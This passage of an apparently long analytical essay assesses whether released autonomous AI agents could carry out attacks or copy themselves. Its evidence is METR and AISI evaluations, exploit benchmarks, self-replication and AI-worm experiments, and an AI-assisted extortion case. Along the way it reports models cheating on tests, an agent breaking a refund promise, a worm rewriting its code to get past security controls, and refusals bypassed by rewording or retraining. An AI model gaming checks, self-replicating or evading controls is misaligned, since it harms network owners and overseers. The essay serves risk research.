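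Anyone who did act on such a belief would release an agent in order to free it from human control. The main risk would be failure, since a weak agent would probably not last long and the public reaction could lead to strict limits on AI. This risk is a reason to wait for a better model. It also makes AI companies' staff relevant, because they may have access to stronger systems than the public does. Kallenborn and Ackerman raise a similar concern about a radicalized computer scientist with access to a suitable data center.

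### Pranksters and experimenters

The programmer behind ChaosGPT is the clearest example of someone giving an agent a hugely destructive goal, and it may well have been a joke. A prankster gets attention or satisfies some curiosity, and a broader goal makes for a funnier video. The prankster loses nothing by leaving the agent unsupervised as long as it is incompetent.

Pranks like ChaosGPT become riskier as models improve, even if the pranksters are no more malicious. Someone who repeated the stunt with a model from late 2026 would have a much more capable agent and might not realize how much more it could do. They would presumably want to stop the agent if it started doing real damage, but they might not be watching when it did. Torres argues that far more people could cause a catastrophe by mistake than would choose to, and pranksters add to the number who could do so by mistake.

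### The argument from numbers

Even if most people in all these groups would never release a harmful agent, the world's population is so large that those who would could still be numerous. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that sizable groups may want to use AI agents to do harm, and mention that sociopaths and psychopaths make up about 3% of the population. Worldwide, that would be about 240 million people.

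This figure doesn't measure how many people want to cause mass harm. The two terms describe lasting patterns of personality and behavior, such as a lack of remorse or a disregard for other people's rights. Someone without remorse may still want money, status or a quiet life, all of which depend on a functioning society. If even a small fraction of 240 million people were trying to commit mass murder, such attacks would be far more common than they are. The figure also leaves out people who have neither condition but hold an apocalyptic belief or a grudge. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves mention shootings and bombings by people who had previously seemed mentally stable.

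Still, even a tiny true rate could be too high, as in Bengio's argument about a public recipe for superintelligence. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Kallenborn and Ackerman quote, imagined millions of people each able to trigger a doomsday machine, so that one person's irrational act or mistake could kill everyone. A released agent differs from such a machine because most attempts may fail.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the assumptions. All four numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose that 10 million people can run a capable agent, that one in 100,000 of them wants to cause mass harm, that one in ten of those acts on the wish in a given year, and that each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of success:

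10,000,000 × 1/100,000 × 1/10 × 1/1,000 = 0.01

This gives 100 people with the intent, ten attempts a year and an average of 0.01 successes a year, or one per century.

| Change to the assumptions | Attempts per year | Successes per year, on average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.01 |
| Ten times as many people have access | 100 | 0.1 |
| One-tenth as many of them want mass harm | 1 | 0.001 |
| Each attempt is ten times as likely to succeed | 10 | 0.1 |
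| 3% of people want mass harm | 30,000 | 30 |

A tenfold change in any one factor turns one success per century into one per decade or one per thousand years. Nobody knows any of these factors to within a factor of ten. Tenfold errors in all four could put the answer anywhere from one success in a million years to 100 a year. Mistaking the 3% figure for a rate of intent, as in the last row, raises the result 3,000-fold.

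The calculation also treats the factors as independent, which they probably aren't. The people with the worst intentions may be less skilled than average, which would lower the result, but one successful attack could inspire imitators. States don't fit the calculation, because there are only about 200 of them and a single government's decision can matter more than the intentions of thousands of individuals.

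The share of people who want to cause mass harm is hard to measure and may not change much from year to year. Their access to capable agents and their chance of success can change much faster, as free models spread and agents improve. Researchers can also directly test some of what determines success by giving an agent a simulated network to attack and recording how far it gets.

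## How far can an agent carry an attack without a person?

By late 2026, the best AI agents could finish well-defined software jobs that would take a skilled person about a week. In tests, they sometimes broke through an entire simulated company network with no human help. They were much less reliable when success was hard to define or check. An agent told to take control of a power grid would face this problem because it would have to define most of the job itself.

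### METR's time horizons

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sums up an agent's ability in one number, the 50% time horizon. This is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the agent is expected to complete half the time.

To find it, METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has the agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve to the results:

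p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the human time, *h* is the horizon, and *β* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long it can keep running. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times come from contractors new to the job, so someone who already knew the system could finish sooner.

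During 2026 the best models became too capable for these tests. In May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often cheated by exploiting bugs in the tests or using methods that the instructions ruled out. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted these attempts as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. An attacker might accept an agent that breaks rules, but a trick that reveals a test's hidden answers wouldn't help against a real network.

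On November 20, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year. METR had to estimate most of the human times for the new tasks instead of measuring them, so "a week" is approximate.

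Outside researchers have more confidence in the trend than in any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the older data, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

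### Simulated attacks on whole networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well agents can break into computers, which most of METR's tasks don't involve. It uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours. Each model gets ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. Tokens are the short pieces of text that language models process.

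In May 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack in six of its ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had done so in three. Mythos Preview also completed AISI's other range, a simulated industrial system that no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts. AISI had tested an earlier version of Mythos Preview, and noted that ability can jump between versions of a model without a new release.

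The results also depend on how much computing the agent may use. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's study of seven models from August 2024 to February 2026, found that each tenfold increase in computing produced roughly the same amount of extra progress, with no sign of leveling off. A well-funded deployer's agent could get further than the agents in the tests, though each further gain would cost ten times as much as the one before.

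In other ways the ranges are easier than real attacks. The agent starts with access to the network, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* notes, so it doesn't have to break in. Nobody is defending the network either, whereas a real company may have staff who notice the intrusion and disconnect the machines the agent needs for its next step. Cheating is a problem here too, and in July 2026 AISI said it had found instances of it in all of its cyber evaluations.

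The goal on a range is also fairly narrow, because AISI chooses the network and decides what counts as success. The tests are good evidence that an agent can carry out a long attack on an undefended network it is already inside, but they don't test whether it could choose a worthwhile target.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

To break into software, an attacker must first find a flaw and then develop an exploit, a working way to take advantage of that flaw. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described a leap in both skills and gave access only to selected organizations. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and found a clear jump only in developing exploits.

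For exploits, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 scored about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were about equal, partly because they were looking at an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on several older tests.

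The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. At 21 notable organizations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for this work, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much funding. In curl, a code library that people had already checked very thoroughly, sometimes with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview did better than the earlier tools.

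Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview was probably better mainly because it raised fewer false alarms and could better judge which flaws were serious. A security team can sort through a hundred doubtful reports by hand, but an unsupervised agent has to sort them itself, and it wastes time or gives itself away if it acts on the wrong ones.

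Newer models are better at developing exploits. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, one of the tests in Epoch AI's index, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitGym, a collection of 898 real flaws, Astra succeeded 42.4% of the time, compared with 30.3% for Sol. ExploitGym's developers told Epoch AI that only 60% to 70% of the flaws can be exploited in the required way, so Astra exploited roughly two-thirds of those. OpenAI ran these tests without the safeguards it applies for ordinary users.

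### The open-weight gap

All the models with these top scores are closed, so they run on servers their providers control. A provider can therefore see an attack in progress and close the account or give its records to the police. An agent left to run for weeks would give the provider thousands of chances to notice it.

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines avoids all this but has to use a weaker model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarizes an estimate from October 16, 2026, which put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. The best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

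Other measurements have produced similar results. In July, AISI found that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. On "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got about as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which had not completed the attack. CAISI, a US government center that tests AI models, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. Epoch AI's later figure comes from a different model and different tests, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

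A six-month gap between closed and open-weight models gives defenders about six months to fix whatever a new closed model can exploit. After that, people can use similar abilities without a provider monitoring them. If the gap stays the same, an open-weight model should match Mythos Preview by around the end of 2026. The Decoder adds that open models are much cheaper to run.

In August, Z.ai said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then released the weights under a license that allows almost any use. Many organizations take much longer than two weeks to update their software.

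The gap between open-weight and closed models matters less if open-weight models are already capable enough for an attack. In late October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working exploits for known flaws in a web browser at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker who can already break into a badly maintained network with an open-weight model gains little from a better closed model and is more likely to be caught using it.

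### How errors compound

Long attacks are difficult partly because small errors accumulate. Suppose an attack has 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time. Its chance of completing the attack is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If the agent is 99% reliable per step, the chance rises to about 82%.

The same arithmetic can be applied in reverse to AISI's results to estimate each model's reliability per step. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in six out of ten attempts, which corresponds to about 98.4% reliability per step. GPT-5.5 completed them in three out of ten, which corresponds to about 96.3%. Ten attempts are too few for exact rates, but a difference of roughly two percentage points per step would be enough to explain why Mythos Preview succeeded twice as often.

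This simple calculation assumes that one mistake makes the whole attack fail. In practice, an agent sees the result of each action and can often try again. If it gets a step right with probability *p*, and notices and repairs a share *r* of its mistakes, the step succeeds with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)*r*. An agent that gets 95% of steps right and repairs four-fifths of its mistakes therefore completes as many steps as one that gets 99% right and repairs none.

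The deployer can also start many attempts and needs only one to work. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success grows with their number. The table shows how repairs and repeated attempts affect the chance of success for an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time.

| Agent with 95% reliability per step | 20-step attack | 100-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no repairs | 36% | 0.6% |
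| One attempt, half of mistakes repaired | 60% | 8% |
| One attempt, four-fifths of mistakes repaired | 82% | 37% |
| Ten attempts, no repairs | 99% | 6% |
| Ten attempts, four-fifths of mistakes repaired | over 99.9% | 99% |

Ten attempts make the short attack almost certain to succeed, even without repairs, but they barely help with the long one unless the agent can repair its mistakes.

The figures for ten attempts overstate the agent's chances because attempts by the same model are not independent. METR found that on tasks close to GPT-5's horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, its overall success rate is 50%. Five independent attempts at that rate would succeed at least once 97% of the time, but the actual figure would be about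 66%, because more attempts don't help with the tasks it always fails.

Defenders make repeated attempts harder still. A failed intrusion can alert the victim, who then closes the way in, and some mistakes, such as wiping the wrong machine, can't be undone. A broad choice of targets therefore helps an unreliable agent. An agent trying to extort money from any company can move on after a failure until it finds one it can attack, whereas an agent that has to black out one particular city has no other target to try.

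### Do the scores carry over to open-ended goals?

METR's November update added some tasks that lack the clear instructions and computer-checkable results of set tasks. In one, agents designed new tests of AI systems for METR's staff to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR did rate Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. METR has only a few such tasks, so it is hard to say how fast models are improving at them.

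Everyday office work shows a similar gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. OpenAI said in November that its models do worse on the jobs its staff give them than on METR's original tasks. According to Faisal, the author Ramez Naam used internal data from OpenAI and Google DeepMind to estimate the longest real-world tasks that models could complete 80% of the time. His estimates were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while extrapolations from METR's chart were 41 and 33 times higher.

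These comparisons probably understate what an attacker could do. An employer wants work that is accurate, well written and suited to the company, but an attacker may be satisfied with anything that works. Many steps in an attack also have a clear result, such as whether a password opens an account. Models are strongest at this kind of work, partly because developers can train them on problems whose answers a computer can check.

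But an open-ended goal also involves decisions that an agent can't easily check, such as whether anybody has noticed it, whether a system is worth attacking, or whether it has done enough and can stop. It may learn that a choice was bad only weeks later, or never. An agent could therefore be excellent at getting into networks and still waste most of its effort on the wrong ones.

### Agents left running for days or weeks

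Several experiments have given agents a broad but harmless goal and left them to pursue it on their own. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs had models run a simulated vending machine business, starting with $500. The agents had to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. These tasks are simple, but the agents had to keep doing them correctly for months of simulated time.

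The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made a profit on average, but every model had runs that went badly wrong. Agents forgot orders or thought deliveries had arrived when they hadn't. Some then became stuck on an imaginary problem and rarely recovered. One decided its business had closed, saw that it was still being charged the daily fee, and tried to report this to the FBI as a crime. The breakdowns weren't clearly linked to when the model's memory filled up, so more memory alone would probably not have prevented them.

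Later models did much better. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6, again starting with $500, ended a simulated year with about $8,000 on average in a newer version of the test. The model also promised a customer a refund and then chose not to pay it. Its instructions were to make as much money as it could, with no suggestion that it cheat customers.

Real customers are harder to deal with than simulated ones. *Project Vend* (2025) describes how a Claude model ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent found suppliers for unusual requests, but it sold metal cubes below cost, let staff talk it into discounts and told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It lost about $200 of its initial $1,000. In a second trial later that year, with newer models, better tools and another agent as a manager, the shop mostly stopped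 losing money, but staff could still talk the agents into bad decisions. The *Wall Street Journal* machine that gave away a games console had the same weakness.

AI Village, a public experiment by the nonprofit Sage, gives several agents their own computers, a group chat and a shared goal. In 2025 the agents raised about $2,000 for charity, and later organized an event in a San Francisco park that drew 23 people, short of their target of 100. That autumn, Claude agents in the Village sent about 300 emails to charities and journalists in two weeks. Most of the emails contained errors or made-up claims, and the agents had invented most of the addresses.

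A harmful agent with the same faults would often undermine its own attack. It might proceed as if it had taken over a system when it hadn't, or spend a week on a target that doesn't exist. Defenders could also mislead it by planting false information. However, these trials used models that are now many months old, and agents on Vending-Bench went from early breakdowns to steady profits in about a year. The trials are therefore better evidence of how agents fail than of how often the latest ones fail.

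### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The most impressive long run by AI agents in 2026 had a goal that was extremely hard to reach but easy to recognize. On September 8, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to Live Science (September 2026), about 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours. If they all worked the whole time, that is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of work for one agent.

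Mathematics suits this approach because a computer can check a proof line by line. The agents could make any number of mistakes as long as one attempt succeeded and the check identified it. Failed attempts used only computing time, no opponent responded to them, and the problem stayed the same. This is close to the ideal case in the table, with many attempts and a reliable way to catch errors.

It is less clear how much of the strategy came from the agents. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. If people chose the approach, the run is better evidence of how well agents carry out a plan than of how well they choose one.

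Parts of an attack resemble this problem. An agent can test an exploit thousands of times on its own copy of the software, where nobody sees the failures, and keep the version that works. It can't rehearse the whole operation this way, because it has no exact copy of the victim's network or of the people who run it. Running many agents is another obstacle. OpenAI has its own computing power, but someone who releases an agent has to pay for every copy, or the agent has to find machines to run on by itself.

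## Could a released agent keep itself running?

ChaosGPT would have stopped as soon as its programmer closed their laptop or OpenAI closed their account. A provider, the police or a deployer who has changed their mind can switch off any agent that depends on one machine or one account. An agent could avoid this by copying its model and harness to other machines and starting the copies there, which researchers call self-replication. It could then keep running after its deployer lost interest or went to prison, and anyone who wanted to stop it would have to find every copy.

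By mid-2026, two research teams had built agents that could keep themselves running on deliberately weak machines. Neither team tested whether such an agent could survive while people tried to remove it.

### Money and computing power

METR described this danger in November 2024 under the name "rogue replication". *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) summarizes METR's threat model as autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown.

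The main resource a released agent needs is computing power. A useful language model needs at least one GPU, a chip that most office computers lack or have only in a weak version. Air and colleagues put the rent for one suitable GPU at $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $9,000 to $17,500 a year. Claude Opus 4.6 made about $7,500 in a simulated year of running a vending machine, which wouldn't have covered the rent. Fraud and extortion may pay much better, but they also give victims a reason to call the police.

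A deployer could instead pay in advance. At those prices, $10,000 would rent one GPU for 7 to 14 months, so an agent might keep running after its deployer's arrest without copying itself. It would still depend on a rental account that the provider could close.

An agent that steals computing power doesn't need a rental account, and each new machine costs its deployer nothing. The agent has to break into a machine with a good enough GPU, install its model there and start a copy.

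### Early tests

*RepliBench* (2025), by Black and colleagues, divided replication into four areas: obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights, installing them on new machines and persisting there. According to Air and colleagues, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. This standard is lenient, because a model that succeeded only 7% of the time would meet it if the tries were independent. RepliBench also tested each skill separately, so a model could do well without being able to carry out the whole sequence.

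In a 2025 experiment by Pan and colleagues, an open-weight model copied itself in 70% of attempts when it already had access to a second machine and did not have to break in.

Models' success rate on the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. No model tried to replicate without being told to, but in a deliberate release the deployer would give that instruction.

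### Palisade's experiment

Air and colleagues at the research organization Palisade Research tested the break-in and the copying together in May 2026. Each agent had to break into another machine, install a model and a harness there, and get the new copy to respond to requests. No human helped during a run. The researchers ran more than 1,000 experiments, many of them to compare different instructions and targets.

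The researchers made the targets easy. Each had one simple security flaw, no defenses, and login details that were easier to reach than usual. Each also had enough GPU power and storage for the model. The table gives the results for the first target, excluding runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Weights it copied | Working copies / runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | Its own | 9 / 47 | 19% |
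| Qwen3.5-35B (open-weight) | Its own | 0 / 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B (open-weight) | Its own | 4 / 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | Its own | 16 / 48 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 2 / 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 6 / 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 29 / 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 0 / 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 0 / 85 | 0% |
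| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 12 / 36 | 33% |

The Claude and GPT models run on their developers' servers and have no access to their own weights, so the researchers had them copy an open-weight model. Opus 4.6's 81% therefore measures how well it can install another model. Air and colleagues treat it as a rough guide to what open-weight models could do once they catch up. Open-weight models trail closed ones by about six months in cybersecurity, so one that performs like Opus 4.6 on this task may already exist. But the strongest models tend to need more hardware, so they can copy themselves to fewer machines.

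Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of its 124 runs, and its success rate falls to 7% if those refusals count as failures. But refusals wouldn't for long stop a determined deployer, who can reword the request or retrain an open-weight model to comply.

Copying was usually harder than breaking in. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target in 30 of 47 runs but produced only 9 working copies. Opus 4.5 gained control in all 37 runs but produced only 6. Runs that failed at the copying stage usually did so because the agent ran out of room for its history or a file transfer took too long. Air and colleagues used general-purpose harnesses, and a better one could fix some of these failures.

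The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India and started Qwen3.6-27B on the first. It broke into the second machine and installed a copy of itself. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the copy there did the same to the fourth. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human involvement after the start. The researchers then ended the experiment while the last copy was still working.

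This shows that a chain is possible, but one success is little evidence of how often chains succeed. In separate tests, the researchers saved each successful copy and started the next round from it themselves. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of attempts at the second step and 6% at the third, excluding refusals.

### When would the copies multiply?

A population of agents grows only if each copy produces, on average, more than one new copy before somebody removes it. If a copy makes *n* attempts in its lifetime and each succeeds with probability *s*, the condition is *n* × *s* > 1. A copy needs more than three attempts at Qwen3.6-27B's success rate of 33%, at least six at 19%, and at least two at 81%.

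Those numbers look easy to reach. Air and colleagues found that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a median of 10 days for an organization to detect an intruder. An agent that made one attempt an hour could make 240 attempts in that time.

However, these success rates apply to machines that the researchers had chosen and weakened. On the internet, an agent would have to find its own targets, and most computers have no suitable GPU or are too well protected. Suppose, for illustration, that one machine in 1,000 is suitable. The success rate per machine tried then falls from 33% to 0.033%, and the agent needs more than 3,000 attempts per copy on average. It could probably rule out most machines in much less than an hour each, but searching so many would make it easier to notice.

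Air and colleagues think that finding GPU servers that are reachable and vulnerable enough is probably the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory. They didn't test this step. They expect it to become easier as capable models get smaller and more organizations install GPUs.

### The Toronto worm

Not every copy needs its own GPU. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes a system in which agents on machines without a GPU send their prompts to a model running on a machine that has one. This lets the agent spread to office computers and even to small connected devices.

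A worm is a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself. NotPetya spread in a few fixed ways that an organization could block, whereas the Toronto worm examines each machine and works out an attack for it. The University of Toronto's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device* explains that the team wanted to test the common assumption that small, free models are too weak to do real damage. The researchers used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one GPU.

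The researchers released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, in an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, five of them designated as having GPUs. On average it gained full control of about 23 machines (70%) and started new agents on about 20 (62%). The longest chains reached seven generations.

The worm succeeded more through repeated attempts than through skill. Only 44% of its attempts to take over a machine worked. Most failures occurred because the model wrote faulty code after correctly identifying the weakness. When one agent failed, another could try again, though the hardest machines withstood many attempts.

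The worm could also exploit flaws that became public after its model's training ended. When the researchers added three machines with such flaws and let the worm look up published descriptions of the flaws, it took over the machines in 41 of 67 attempts. Organizations that take weeks to install security updates would be exposed to a worm like this even if its model were quite old.

The figure of 20 machines comes from runs in which the worm copied only its harness, not its model. To save GPUs, Guan and colleagues ran the model on shared servers. They tested the full process, including copying the model, separately on real GPUs, and it worked in 22 of 32 attempts. They argue that the shared servers did not inflate the number of machines reached, because new agents can always fall back on a model already running elsewhere, but they accept that a real worm might spread more slowly.

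The experiment shows that the agent can adapt to many kinds of machine. But every machine in the main network had at least one exploitable weakness, and none had software to detect or block the attack, so the experiment doesn't show how far the agent would get in a well-maintained network where only a few machines are vulnerable.

### Surviving a search

Guan and colleagues say that disabling any subset of the infected machines would not stop the worm, because the rest would keep working and could reinfect cleaned machines. This seems too strong. Agents on machines without GPUs depend on models running on other machines, so if defenders disconnected every machine that ran a model, the remaining agents could not do anything new. The Toronto network had only five such machines. On the internet there could be many more, belonging to different owners in different countries who might not cooperate.

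Neither team tested an agent that was trying to hide. The Toronto researchers deliberately left out anything that would help their worm conceal itself. Nobody was looking for the worm or pursuing Palisade's agents.

An agent that copies itself leaves signs, but they are often least conspicuous on the machines best suited to running the copy. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes, and running them keeps a GPU busy. Air and colleagues point out that this looks normal at a company that works with AI, where people move large models every day. The same traffic would stand out at a small accounting firm, but such a firm is unlikely to own the right GPUs.

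Doing harm makes it harder for an agent to stay hidden. An agent that uses a few stolen GPUs may go unnoticed for months, whereas one that attacks a power company gives investigators a reason to look for it. They could use what they learn from the first copy to search for others. An agent with a destructive goal might survive longest by waiting, but a deployer who has stopped supervising it cannot be sure that it will wait, or that it will ever act.

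A deployer could try to keep some control by building in a limit, such as a date when every copy shuts down. The Toronto worm had a safeguard to stop it from running outside the laboratory. But it also rewrote its own code several times when an attack failed or a security control blocked it, although nobody had told it to improve itself. The researchers therefore enforced its containment from outside the machines it could take over, rather than relying on limits inside them. Someone who releases an agent onto the internet has no such outside layer, so a built-in shutdown date might not last.

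### The 100,000 agents of November 2026

The *Rogue Replication Timeline* is a fictional forecast that branches off from *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario about rapid AI progress. In it, a model capable of replicating without human control appears in early 2026, and the first wave of rogue agents follows about six months later, once a good enough model becomes free to download. Some people release agents carelessly and others do so on purpose, often with some cryptocurrency to get started. By November 2026 about 100,000 are running:

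- 70% try to earn money, mostly to pay for more computing power
- 20% carry out cyberwarfare for states
- 7% have miscellaneous goals, some of them kind
- 3%, or about 3,000, have destructive goals, in some cases because a curious person repeated the ChaosGPT experiment

The forecast was fairly good on capability. In the spring of 2026, open-weight models could copy themselves from one machine to another, at least when the targets were easy. The forecast seems to have been less accurate about the population of agents. In May, just before the first wave it predicted, Air and colleagues believed they were the first to show a model breaking into a machine and copying itself there from start to finish. In June, Guan and colleagues were still presenting a proof of concept in a sealed network.

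A population of 100,000 would also be hard to overlook. If each agent rented its own GPU at $1 to $2 an hour, they would spend about $0.9 billion to $1.75 billion a year. Sharing GPUs would reduce the bill, but the agents would still have to earn or steal a lot of money, and cloud companies and fraud victims would notice. This is good evidence that no population of that size exists. It doesn't rule out a few agents running on stolen machines, which might leave no public trace.

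One explanation for the difference is that the forecast's agents start with money and can rent computing power, whereas researchers supplied the machines in the two experiments. Neither experiment showed that an agent can earn enough to cover its own costs. People may also have had little reason to release such agents, since a criminal who wants the profits would prefer to keep control.

The forecast's explanation for the small share of destructive agents is more convincing than its totals. Governments and AI companies go after the most harmful agents first, so agents that earn money and cause less trouble are more likely to survive.

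### Replication in company safety policies

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a policy on which abilities in a new model require stronger safeguards. Both companies used to give replication more prominence in these policies.

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, required stronger safeguards for a model that could replicate and adapt on its own. In October 2024 the company turned this threshold into a "checkpoint", which would trigger only more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains in its changelog that the company had set the original threshold partly to have one in place while it learned more about the threats, and later decided that replication at that level didn't require the stronger safeguards. The July 2026 version has no threshold for replication. Of its four thresholds, two are for chemical and biological weapons, one is for misaligned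 systems in high-stakes settings and one is for automated research.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes replication a "research category", which means the company studies it but does not hold up a model's release over it. OpenAI gives its closest attention to abilities that meet five criteria, including that the harm is severe and that tests can measure the ability. It judged its understanding of the threat from replication "not yet sufficiently mature". OpenAI's definition of replication explicitly includes a model that replicates because somebody told it to, so it covers deliberate release.

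The definition leaves out replication that relies on an ability OpenAI already tracks, such as hacking. Agents like Palisade's and Toronto's, which spread by breaking into machines, would therefore fall under cybersecurity, which has stricter rules. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the highest cybersecurity threshold, which requires stronger safeguards.

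The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objects that a company should track replication even if it cannot name a particular harm, because nobody can list every dangerous thing an autonomous system might do. OpenAI's approach makes sense if replication only adds to harms that other thresholds already cover. But a hacking test only measures whether an agent can get into a machine, and an agent that can also spread is much harder to remove.

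OpenAI still covers the subject in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for meeting legal requirements. There, the highest level of loss-of-control risk includes a model that can acquire resources while people try to stop it. The company calls most of these levels exploratory. Its main framework may also change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version was on the way.

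METR, too, has been working on broader questions. Its *Progress Report* (2025) describes projects on the overall risk of losing control of AI, the abilities that could lead to it, and automated monitoring, but does not single out replication.

The companies' policies apply only to their own models. The agents that copied their own weights in Palisade's experiment all ran on Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, so a stricter threshold at Anthropic or OpenAI would not have affected them.

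## What have attackers done with autonomous agents so far?

Between August 2025 and December 2026, companies and governments reported a series of attacks in which AI agents helped break into real networks and steal data. The victims included healthcare providers, financial institutions and government agencies. Such attacks became much easier to set up over those months. But apart from stunts such as ChaosGPT, there is no public case of someone giving an agent a harmful, open-ended goal and leaving it to work alone.

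Most of the evidence comes from companies that sell AI models or security products. Each saw only part of an attack and chose what to publish.

### Extortion, summer 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to extort money. In about a month, the operation may have affected at least 17 organizations, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish what the agent had stolen, instead of encrypting files as a ransomware gang would. Ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin. Anthropic does not say whether anybody paid.

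Claude decided how to get into networks, which data to take and how to word the threats. It also analyzed the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand. The criminal had given it written guidance on methods and on which targets to put first, but had no fixed list of victims and attacked whichever organizations turned out to have weaknesses. The goal was therefore broader than attacking one named company, but it was still a specific kind of crime with an obvious end point for each victim.

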